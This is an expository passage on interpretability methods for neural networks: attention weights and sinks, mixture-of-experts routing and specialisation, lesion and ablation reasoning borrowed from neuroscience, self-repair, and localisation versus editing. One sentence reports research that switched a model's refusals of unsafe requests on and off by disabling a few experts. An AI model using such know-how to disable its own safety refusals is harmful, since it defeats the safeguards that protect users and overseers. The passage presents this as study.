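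Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence for attention came from testing how well a much simpler network, which processes each word without its neighbours, judged film reviews using attention weights from different sources. It scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with weights from the recurrent network and 0.700 with weights from an imitator. The recurrent network's weights therefore contain useful information about which words matter for judging reviews. This is a weaker claim than saying that the recurrent network reached a particular verdict because of those words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should make people cautious about the stronger claim.

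People still use attention as an explanation, sometimes with an extra check. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a case and highlights the sentences with the most attention. The researchers removed those sentences to see whether the prediction changed. This test is better evidence than the attention weights that the prediction relies on those sentences.

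In other cases the weights are uninformative. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why a language model told not to use a certain word sometimes uses it anyway. In the conditions that produced most failures, the words "Do not" got 0.6% of the attention whether the model obeyed or not, so a drop in attention to them doesn't explain the failures. The forbidden word got 1.2% when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it didn't.

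### Heavy weight on an empty token

Current language models are *transformers*, which have hundreds or thousands of attention mechanisms called *heads*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and all the earlier ones. It then adds up their *value vectors*, which are lists of numbers computed from their hidden states, in proportion to the weights:

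*o* = Σⱼ αⱼ*v*ⱼ

The network adds this output to the token's own state.

Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, and researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues measured this in Meta's Llama 3.1 models in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). In the largest model, about 78% of the 16,128 heads gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. In the smallest, 46% of heads did. The first token is often just a marker for the beginning of the text, and because tokens can draw only on earlier ones, its state cannot contain anything about the text that follows. If attention showed what a model relies on, these models would be relying mostly on a token with no information about the text.

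*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, so even a large attention weight on it adds little to the output. The softmax function makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. In that case, putting most of the weight on the first token leaves the current token's state almost unchanged.

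Barbero and colleagues examine one attention head in Google's Gemma 7B model. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head gives it nearly all its attention weight, and the apostrophe has the longest value vector in the example. Otherwise the head gives its weight to the first token, which has the shortest value vector, so the head does almost nothing.

We can also work out what the weight on the first token does accomplish. In the analysis in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token has weight α₀ and a value vector of roughly zero. The sum then needs only the other tokens, and we can rewrite it as

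*o* = (1 − α₀) × Σⱼ [αⱼ / (1 − α₀)] *v*ⱼ.

The weights in square brackets add up to 1, so the sum is what the head would output if the first token were not there. The factor in front scales that output. Suppose a head gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.08 to "cat" and 0.02 to "the". Without the first token, "cat" would get 0.8 and "the" 0.2, and the output would be ten times as large.

The attention weight on a sink matters even though the token contributes almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues trained small language models with a fixed marker at the start of every text and then removed the marker. The loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, meaning the models became much worse at predicting text. Some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input, since these models had never trained without the marker. Models trained without a fixed marker put the weight on whatever token came first. Barbero and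 colleagues think sinks keep tokens from blending into one another as they pass through many layers. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' states if the starting marker was missing.

A head that puts heavy weight on a sink is not always idle. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish idle heads from *broadcasting* heads, in which the sink has an ordinary value vector that the head adds to every token. Both appear as a bright vertical stripe in a picture of the attention weights. In a large image model, they found idle sinks mostly in the early and middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and broadcasting sinks mostly in the deeper layers.

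They confirmed the difference by intervening. Setting an idle sink's value vector to zero barely changed the model's final description of the image, but giving it the value of an ordinary token or removing the attention to it was disruptive. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution changed the result. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found a similar shared contribution in models that process sound and video, where suppressing the sink pattern worsened performance on two tests.

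Whether a head is dormant can also depend on the input. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work by Guo and colleagues, who switched off individual heads in a Llama 2 model. Switching off a head did no harm on Wikipedia articles, where it was dormant, but the same head could matter for text from the programming site GitHub. Attention weights give the proportions in which a head mixes the value vectors. We also need the vectors themselves, and preferably an intervention, to know whether the mixture matters.

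### How a router selects experts

The word "expert" came into neural networks with a more definite meaning. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton trained several small networks together with a gating network that set how much each contributed to the answer. They wanted each small network to handle its own subset of cases, and the system did divide a vowel-recognition task into simpler parts.

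Large language models now use mixtures of experts mainly to save computation. Where an ordinary transformer has one large block in each layer, these models have many smaller blocks, the experts, and run only a few of them for each token. The router starts from the token's hidden state *h* and a table of learned weights *P*, with one row for each expert:

*g* = *Ph*

The result *g* holds one score per expert. The router turns the scores into weights with softmax and keeps the *k* highest. If *S* is the set of selected experts, *w*ₑ the weight of expert *e* and *F*ₑ(*h*) its output, then the layer's output is

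*y* = Σ *w*ₑ*F*ₑ(*h*), summed over the experts in *S*.

For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With *k* = 2, only the first two run. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer, and the research model OLMoE selects 8 of 64.

Routers can easily end up sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others undertrained, so developers often add a *load-balancing loss* that penalises uneven use. Neither this loss nor the end-task loss assigns any expert a subject. Some designs don't learn the routing at all. Roller and colleagues (2021) used a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns tokens to experts without regard to the tokens' meaning. The parts of such a network are still called "experts", although nobody chose their inputs to make up a subject.

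Someone who says that the experts in a language model specialise may mean only that they differ from one another. They may also mean that the experts differ by subject, so that one handles medicine and another law, or that an expert's subject predicts what will happen if we disable or boost it. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

### Experts are not interchangeable

Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, tested whether experts differ in six mixture-of-experts models. They collected the hidden states that each router sent to each expert and found the 128 main directions along which those states varied. If experts handled separate regions of the hidden-state space, the directions for one expert should be far from those for another. Instead, the distance between experts was about the same as the variation within a single expert's region, with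 a typical ratio of 0.97.

The overlap did not make the experts interchangeable. Tian and colleagues measured how much of a token's state was left uncaptured by the directions of the experts the router had selected for it, and compared this with other sets of experts of the same size and similar workload. The other sets left more uncaptured in all 18 of the layers they checked, typically by 28%. In tests on three of the models, adding the lower-ranked of a token's selected experts improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

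These results are good evidence that experts differ and that the choice among them matters. But directions in a hidden state aren't labeled by subject, so the experts could differ in grammar, position or something that matches no human category.

### Whether experts differ by subject

In 2024, the developers of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral, checked whether its experts specialized by topic. "Surprisingly, we do not observe obvious patterns in the assignment of experts" based on topic, they wrote. But the developers of DeepSeek-V3, OLMoE and dots.llm1 reported that texts from different domains tend to activate markedly different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), who cite these reports in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, think Mixtral was probably an exception because of the way its developers created its experts from an existing network.

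Wang and colleagues accept that such differences exist and explain them without giving any expert a subject. The router only multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table, so similar states must get similar scores. For two tokens *i* and *j*,

|*Phᵢ* − *Phⱼ*| ≤ ‖*P*‖ × |*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*|,

where ‖*P*‖ is the most that the table can stretch any vector. They prove a tighter version of this bound and find the expected pattern in five models. The reverse does not hold, since tokens with very different states sometimes went to the same experts. Whole texts behaved in the same way. A web page and a mathematical text usually had less similar states than two texts of the same kind, and so they used less similar experts.

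On this account, an expert that is active on mathematics is active on a region of hidden states that mathematical text often occupies. Other text may occupy the same region, depending on how the model arranges its states, which researchers don't understand well. A word's region also changes with its context. In gpt-oss-20b, the first layer sent the word "apple" to much the same experts in everyday and programming contexts, but the overlap fell in later layers.

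Load balancing can also stop routing from depending on what the tokens in a text have in common. Suppose the tokens share a component μ, so that each state is *hᵢ* = μ + ξᵢ, where ξᵢ is what distinguishes that token. Its scores are then *P*μ + *P*ξᵢ. If *P*μ is larger for the third expert than for the others, every token gets a bonus for that expert, which becomes overloaded. Wang and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that load balancing pushes *P*μ towards the same value for every expert. Adding the same number to every score changes neither their order nor their softmax weights, so μ then has no effect on routing.

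They observed this suppression in gpt-oss-20b and found no sign of it in two models that balance their experts without such a loss, though those models also differ in other ways. The argument matters for specialisation by subject because a text's subject may be part of what its tokens share. If developers balance the load over small batches of text that cover only a few subjects, the loss penalises sending all the medical tokens to one medical expert. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be why specialisation disappeared when Qiu and colleagues (2025) balanced over small batches.

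Their best-known figure comes from solutions by 60 models to 30 contest mathematics problems. They recorded which experts each solution activated in three mixture-of-experts models, then found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the work. They measured the overlap between two solutions by dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, as did solutions to different problems by the same model. Two solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped much more.

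The 60% figure is hard to interpret. If all experts worked equally often, each set would contain 80% of them, and two such sets chosen at random would overlap by about 67% (0.64 divided by 0.96). Real texts use experts less evenly, so the overlap expected by chance is lower, but it may still be large. The more informative result is that the choice of experts depended about as much on who wrote a solution as on which problem it solved. This counts against the idea that experts track the particular content of a problem, but it doesn't rule out broader mathematical experts, because every text compared was mathematical.

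### Several subjects in one expert

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) looked directly at what each expert responds to. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into a few features chosen from tens of thousands. Many of these features are active on something people can describe, such as the names of spices. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

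An expert's 20 features should all fall into one cluster if the expert has a single narrow subject, and into about 16.6 of the 50 clusters if they are a random collection (50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰)). The average was 10.8 clusters for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, about a third of the way from the random figure to one cluster. One expert was active on both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs", and another on both medical conditions and electronic components.

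One cluster is a strict standard because fifty clusters divide meaning quite finely, and a real medical expert might well have separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and procedures. The averages are therefore stronger evidence against specialization in narrow subjects than in broad ones. Combinations like spices and programming commands are harder to fit into any subject. Lasy and colleagues suggest that one expert can learn to process both without much interference because texts about spices seldom contain programming commands.

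They then tested whether a description could predict the routing. One language model wrote a description of each expert from 45 of its features, and another used the description to judge whether the expert would be active on tokens in new passages. On gpt-oss-20b, the average F1 score was 0.49, compared with 0.30 for a list of the 100 tokens that most often went to the expert. On OLMoE the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. Always answering "active" would score 0.26, because the expert was active in only 15% of the passages. (Herbst and colleagues reported scores above 0.8 for most experts with another method, but the expert was active in half of their passages, where always answering "active" scores 0.67.)

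These descriptions improve on token lists, but they are still often wrong. With one version of the method, experts that the descriptions marked as active were active 47% of the time. To reach that accuracy, the descriptions had to list several unrelated subjects. The result supports the claim that experts differ in ways people can partly describe, but it counts against naming each expert after one subject.

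### Whether a subject predicts an intervention

So far the labels have come from the inputs on which experts are active. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, labelled experts by their outputs. Their language model is tiny by current standards, with about 80 million weights, and it has 8,192 experts. Each expert computes one number from the hidden state and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the state. Because the vector is fixed, Ternovtsii and Bilak could work out which words it makes more likely. One expert's top words included "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another's included "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome".

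For about 15% of the experts, the top ten words all belonged to one category. Another 8% turned one kind of content into another, such as verb stems into endings. A further 12% dealt with very common tokens and stray symbols, and the remaining 65% had mixed vocabularies. The paper describes these experts as having a single meaning "by construction", but its count does not support this for most of them.

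Ternovtsii and Bilak then tested some of the labels by blocking experts. Blocking an expert labelled for time words lowered the probability of time words by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking one labelled for place names lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking a random expert had no effect. Blocking the experts labelled for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect either, because the router seldom selected them for the test prompts. Their labels may have correctly described what these experts would add to the text, but they didn't help predict what would happen without them.

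Boosting experts worked more widely. This model's router gives each token a position in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose positions point in the most similar directions. Moving tokens towards the time expert's position made time words more likely on 43 of 44 prompts, including ones unrelated to time such as "The recipe calls for", with a typical increase of 321%. Boosting experts for eight other categories, such as emotion, money and small numbers, also shifted the output in the predicted direction, though the increase for social words was only 3%.

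However, moving a token changes its similarity to every expert in the layer, so the boosted expert may not have produced the whole effect. A cleaner test was to replace the place-name expert's output vector without changing the routing. This cut the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on the others.

These are the clearest cases in which an expert's label predicted the effect of an intervention. They cover only a selected minority of very simple experts, and the labels describe what the experts output rather than when they are active. Each expert in gpt-oss-20b is far larger and could do many unrelated jobs. Lasy and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues (2025) in which routing became easier to interpret as the number of experts grew, so the two sets of findings may well be compatible.

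Lasy and colleagues also describe some success with larger models. One study removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its ability to write code, and another switched a model's refusals of unsafe requests on and off by disabling a few experts. They argue that such results show an expert takes part in a task, but not what else it does. This matters most for side effects. Disabling a "code expert" to stop a model from writing C may work, but it may also damage the model's recipes if the same expert handles spices.

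Activity can also mislead researchers about which experts a model could do without. Wang and colleagues found that in the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts while the model was reading them. In each of the last two layers, they kept only the 12 of 32 experts that were most active on a single handwritten paragraph. The model's prediction error on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%, so the other 20 experts appeared dispensable. When they included the answers too, the error rose substantially.

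## What damage shows: lesions, ablation and localization

Disabling a component seems a better test of its function than recording its activity. If a network starts to misread "the film was not good" once a researcher disables its "negation detector", the network was depending on that component. Neurologists have reasoned this way about brain damage, or *lesions*, since the nineteenth century. In its simplest form, the argument is that if removing part Z impairs ability X, then Z does X.

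A system can depend on a part for many reasons, so the effect of removing the part may not reveal its function. The psychologist Richard Gregory gave a well-known example in his 1961 essay *The Brain as an Engineering Problem*. Removing a resistor from a radio may make the radio howl. The resistor only limits a current, and the howl comes from what the rest of the circuit does without that limit, for instance when an amplifier starts to amplify its own output. Gregory noted that neurophysiologists had proposed "suppressor regions" in the brain by reasoning similar to that which would make the resistor a howl suppressor. Removing a part leaves us with a different machine, and we need to know the circuit to work out what the part did in the original.

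### The locality assumption

The lesion argument is safer if the undamaged components continue to function as they did before the damage. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the "locality" assumption. If it holds, the difference between the healthy system and the damaged one is what the missing part contributed. Farah argued that it probably does not hold for brains in general, because their parts interact.

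One of Farah's examples concerned patients who have lost much of their knowledge of living things but still know about tools and furniture. This pattern doesn't require the brain to have a separate store for living things. Farah and James McClelland had built a network with some units for visual features and others for what things do or are used for, but none specifically for living things. The network represented living things mostly by their visual features, so destroying visual units impaired its performance on living things far more than on nonliving objects. The damage also impaired retrieval of the non-visual features of living things, because the units for those features, though intact, had depended on input from the visual ones.

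Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, found Farah's case convincing but complained that she offered no research strategy that works without the locality assumption. Another reply, *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), objected that researchers can give up locality without adopting networks that spread each piece of knowledge over many units, and that many neuropsychologists had already stopped relying on locality.

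### Double dissociation

A single deficit is limited evidence, because a patient who fails at task A but manages task B may fail only because A is harder, so that any damage would affect it first. Neuropsychologists therefore looked for a *double dissociation*, in which one patient has trouble with A but not B and another has trouble with B but not A. Some people with amnesia, for example, can repeat a telephone number but cannot remember a conversation from an hour ago. Other patients can hold only a couple of digits in mind but learn new facts fairly normally.

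A short argument shows why this is stronger. Suppose that both tasks draw on one resource, *r*, and that more of it never makes anyone worse at either. If the first patient does better than the second on task B, the first must have more of the resource:

*b*(*r*₁) > *b*(*r*₂), so *r*₁ > *r*₂.

If the second patient does better on task A, then

*a*(*r*₂) > *a*(*r*₁), so *r*₂ > *r*₁.

They cannot both be true, so a difference in one shared resource cannot explain the two patients. Many researchers went further and concluded that the brain has a separate module for each task.

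David Plaut showed in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) that this further step can fail. He examined a network that he and Tim Shallice had built to read words aloud through their meanings. Connections from the letters produced a rough version of a word's meaning, and a feedback loop then moved it towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Concrete words such as "bed" had many more features of meaning than abstract ones, so the loop helped them more. Damaging the connections from the letters mostly impaired abstract words, because the loop could still correct many concrete ones. Severe damage to the loop mostly impaired concrete words.

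The network produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words even though it had no module for either, because every word used both routes. The dissociation reflected a division between producing a rough meaning and correcting it. Labelling the routes "abstract-word reader" and "concrete-word reader" would therefore have misdescribed a real difference. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size and kind had different effects depending on which connections they hit. He took this as a warning against drawing conclusions from a single patient.

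Lesions still provide useful evidence. A deficit shows that the system needed the part for that task, under those conditions. A double dissociation rules out any theory on which the two tasks differ only in how much of one resource they need. Researchers can also lesion rival computer models and compare the deficits with those of patients, as Farah and Plaut did. But they then need a theory of how the intact system works before they can learn much from the lesion about what the part does.

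### Lesions in a chip with a known design

Lesion studies of brains are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and the Atari games console. Engineers designed this chip and know what its parts do. Another team had already reconstructed its wiring from photographs, which made it possible to simulate all 3,510 transistors they had mapped.

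Jonas and Kording treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's three behaviours. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, started a game and checked whether the processor drew the first frame. If it did not, they counted that behaviour as lost.

| Effect of forcing the transistor on | Number of transistors | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
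| One game fails | 186 | 5% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors whose loss stopped only one game implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. The usual lesion argument would still class each of them as specific to the game it stopped. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", after suggesting, tongue in cheek, that there might be "a Donkey Kong transistor".

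Suppose that Donkey Kong subtracts two numbers before it draws its first frame, while the other games subtract only after drawing theirs. If the test stopped at the first frame, a transistor needed for subtraction would look specific to Donkey Kong. It might no longer look specific if researchers tested a later moment in Pitfall or added a fourth game, even though the chip had not changed. In the debate about the "pain-selective" brain region, the label also depended on which alternatives researchers had compared.

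Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as one sum, and then damaged it. All three games use many of the same operations, so the difference between two games does not isolate any of them. The same problem arises when a network is tested on "mathematics" and "law". If disabling a component harms only the mathematics score, the component might handle mathematics, or it might handle digits, brackets or long chains of steps.

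Recording activity did no better. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the most recent pixel, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show was directly involved in setting that brightness.

Damage to larger parts can give more sensible labels. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist with a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. She picks out the few that have trouble only with their displays and finds that the damage overlaps at the video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, which would help someone repair the computer but explains little about how the card produces a picture. Jonas and Kording likewise suggest that destroying the whole graphics chip in their own system might roughly separate its function from the processor's.

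### Recovery and knock-on effects

The conclusion we draw from a lesion can also depend on its timing. In *Acute Off-Target Effects of Neural Circuit Manipulations* (2015), Timothy Otchy and colleagues studied a zebra finch brain region that sends signals to a region controlling song. Temporarily silencing the first region immediately disrupted the birds' songs. Destroying it permanently also disrupted the songs at first, but they recovered within days. If the region were essential for singing, destroying it should have done at least as much harm as briefly silencing it.

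They found that silencing the region disrupted activity in the song-control region downstream. After a permanent lesion, that activity returned to normal over the following days. The sudden loss of input had disturbed a region that could eventually do its job without it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses these birds to illustrate that the effect of an intervention depends on both the targeted part and the rest of the system.

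An artificial network's weights stay fixed during an ablation, but the components after the damaged one receive different inputs, so their outputs change at once, sometimes in ways that make up for the loss. Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by comparing a component's direct contribution with the effect of removing it. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

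Researchers removed individual heads in several families of language models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so that removing a head that had helped predict the correct token raised that token's score.

Part of the repair comes from rescaling. These models divide their final internal state by a measure of its size before they compute scores. Removing a helpful head usually makes the state smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the correct token's score is 15 and the head contributes 0.5, removing the head would lower the score to 14.5 without rescaling. But if rescaling raises all scores by 2%, the result is 14.79, and the head appears to have contributed only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda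 estimate that rescaling might explain about 30% of the self-repair they measured.

Another part of the repair comes from components that were already counteracting the missing one. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) studied this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Three heads copy the name "Mary" into the answer, and some other heads lower the score of a name that the model is already predicting. When researchers remove the copying heads, the others have less to suppress, so the score for "Mary" falls less than expected. Two of the suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair. Some other heads had done little before the ablation and started to help only afterwards.

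Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair would have a single explanation or follow simple rules. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a rule for at least some of it. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, just one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of only deleting these core neurons' signal, they varied its strength and measured how much other units further on contributed to the right answer. If λ is the strength of the signal, with +1 for normal, 0 for none and −1 for fully reversed, a unit's contribution was close to

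*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ.

Here *own* is what the unit contributes when the core signal is absent, and γ is how much its contribution changes with that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a *counterweight*. For example, if *own* is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the unit contributes −0.3 in the intact model and +0.2 once the signal is gone. In an ablation study, the unit would seem to compensate for the missing signal, but it follows the same formula in both cases.

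Of the 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. These results count against the idea that the units stay idle until something breaks. But they cover only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected the units for their association with words about truth and falsity, so the results may not explain self-repair in general.

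Like redundancy, self-repair can make an important component look dispensable, and removing several components together can help reveal this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a test on eight known "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small. The researchers first ranked 141 heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking. When they ranked the heads by how much more each one mattered after they removed the three main heads, the figure was 94%.

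Neuroscientists have used the same approach to study how mice prepare a movement. In a 2016 experiment recounted by Hu and colleagues, Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain. This disturbed its activity, but the normal pattern soon returned. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the mouse had to move. Either side could therefore maintain the plan and help restore it in the other, which silencing one side at a time could not have shown.

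### What replaces the missing activity

When researchers ablate a component of a neural network, they have to choose a value to replace its output, because the next layer still needs an input. *Zero ablation* sets the output to zero. *Mean ablation* replaces it with its average over many inputs, and *resample ablation* replaces it with its value on another input, usually a random one. People tend to describe all three as removing the component, but they can have very different effects.

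Ahmad and colleagues' scale makes this easy to calculate. Let *m* be the midpoint between a neuron's activity on a statement and on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and let Δ be the second activity minus the first. Replacing the activity with a value *v* then gives a signal strength of

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ.

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Then *m* is 5 and Δ is −2, so λ is *v* − 5.

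| Replacement | Value | Signal strength λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | +1 (normal) |
| Activity on the false partner | 4 | −1 (reversed) |
| Average over a dataset | 5.2 | +0.2 (nearly absent) |
| Activity on a random statement | 7 | +2 (doubled) |
| Zero | 0 | −5 (reversed and five times as strong) |

In this example, zero ablation sends the rest of the network a very strong signal that the statement is false, rather than removing the neuron's signal. Resampling happens to strengthen the original signal. Mean ablation comes closest to removing it. But the size of the dose also depends on the data, and the same average would produce a much larger dose for a pair of statements whose activities were 5.9 and 6.1.

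In Pythia-160M, a small research model, Rushing and Nanda found that setting the output of one last-layer head to zero could raise the score of the correct token even when the head had been helping to predict it. No later head or layer could have caused the rise, so it had to come from the rescaling. Someone who tried only zero ablation might have concluded that the head was harmful. Jonas and Kording made a similar choice when they forced each transistor on, and forcing it off could have stopped a different set of games.

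An ablation might also do damage because it makes a large change at a sensitive place. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, devised a control for this. They calculated the change that mean ablation makes to a block's output, shuffled its values across the output's channels, and applied the shuffled change instead. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but no longer has any particular relation to what the block computed. If it does as much damage as the real ablation, the damage is poor evidence about what the block computes.

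MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. On 50,000 images, real and shuffled ablations reduced the accuracy of its smallest version by almost the same amount, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. The test could detect a difference in other networks. In DeiT-Small, for example, real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones. But removing one block from the smallest MambaVision reduced accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, which left little room for any difference. When Kousar and Zia adjusted for this, MambaVision's accuracy result was similar to that of Swin-T, another comparison network.

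The control is still useful for labels because, in each MambaVision stage that contains both types, the Mamba blocks come first and the attention blocks last. The attention positions were several times more sensitive to a change of the same size, so a researcher who compared ordinary ablations could credit attention with importance that partly comes from its position in the network.

Kousar and Zia also removed all the blocks of one type together. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately, and by far more than it did with shuffled changes to the same blocks. So the content of the blocks mattered, although the network could work without almost any one of them.

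### Finding a location and using it

If an experiment has correctly located an ability, an engineer might expect to change the ability by changing that location. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Earlier researchers had located facts by causal tracing. They garbled the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the normal activity at one place at a time. Restoring certain middle layers brought the answer back, so these layers seemed to store the fact.

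Hase and colleagues then edited weights in different layers to change the model's answer, and checked whether the edits worked best where tracing had located the fact. For replacing one fact with another, the tracing results were essentially no help in choosing which layer to edit, and edits could succeed in layers that tracing had not picked out. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

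Both results can be correct, because the experiments measured different things. Restoring activity shows where information is enough to bring back an answer, while editing shows where a change is enough to override one. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, suggest that researchers may have misidentified what the middle layers do because they had found a place that mattered without working out the steps that lead to the answer. The label "stores the fact" described a location and did not predict the effect of an edit there.

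The reverse inference, from a deficit to the location of the damage, has its own difficulties. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, studied it in LLaVA-Vicuna, which can describe pictures and has 40 language layers. They damaged one layer at a time by adding random noise to its weights, varying the share of units affected and the strength of the noise, for a total of 4,840 combinations. After each one, the model named 175 drawings from a test for people who have lost language after a stroke, and the researchers sorted its answers into seven types, such as correct, related in meaning or not a real word.

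A separate network was then trained to infer the damage from the answers. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the true share of units affected and 0.58 with the true noise strength. It identified the exact layer in only 14.8% of cases (2.5% by chance), but it came within five layers in 77.6% (27.5% by chance). A few of its misses were unavoidable because one in eleven combinations affected 0% of the units, which left no damage to locate.

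When Yang and colleagues applied the estimated damage to a fresh copy of the model, it closely reproduced the original pattern of errors in 81.4% of cases. Getting the exact layer right made no detectable difference, but choosing the layer at random in a repeat of the test reduced the success rate from 79.9% to 62.8%. Replacing the estimated share and strength of the damage with averages reduced it from 79.9% to 42.4%. The standard for success was fairly lenient, because two patterns had to match on only seven numbers.

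Yang and colleagues think many of the middle layers may do overlapping work, though they accept that their method may have missed clues to where the damage was. Either way, damage to different layers of this model could cause similar errors, so a pattern of errors was weak evidence that any particular layer was damaged. The team tested only one model and added noise to whole layers, so damage to single heads might be easier to locate.

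### From causal relevance to causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal role from its *causal relevance*, which means only that changing the component changes the behaviour. An ablation can establish relevance while several accounts of the role remain possible. They advise stating the proposed operation in advance and using it to predict where and when the effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same.

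Consider the "negation detector" again. Suppose that disabling it makes the network judge "The film was not good" to be positive. The component might work out when a sentence negates something, it might merely respond to the word "not", or it might supply something that every judgement needs. Testing more sentences separates these accounts:

| Sentence | If it works out negation | If it responds to "not" | If every judgement needs it |
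| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The film was not good" | impaired | impaired | impaired |
| "The film was anything but good" | impaired | unaffected | impaired |
| "The film was good" | unaffected | unaffected | impaired |

The original ablation corresponds to the top row, where all three accounts predict the same result. Self-repair can still hide an effect in the other rows, and a badly chosen replacement value can create one, so the researcher should repeat the test with different replacement values and look at what later components do.

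Vilas and colleagues want an explanation to go beyond giving each part a role. It should specify the problem the network solves, the steps by which it solves it, the basic operations that carry out those steps, and the parts that implement the operations. For factual recall, the problem might be to complete "France, capital, ___" with "Paris". The network might raise the scores of things associated with France and of things associated with capitals, combine the two sets of scores, and pick the highest. If a middle layer performs the France step, its output should favour things associated with France whatever the question. Finding that the layer matters for the answer "Paris" would not test this prediction.

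They also recommend *severe tests*, which a wrong explanation would probably fail. Researchers should ask how likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent when it is, and one way to find out is to try the method on a system whose design they know. Jonas and Kording's experiment tested the single-lesion method in this way. The chip had no transistors dedicated to particular games, but the method still picked out 186 candidates.

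## Comparing a part's output with its assigned job

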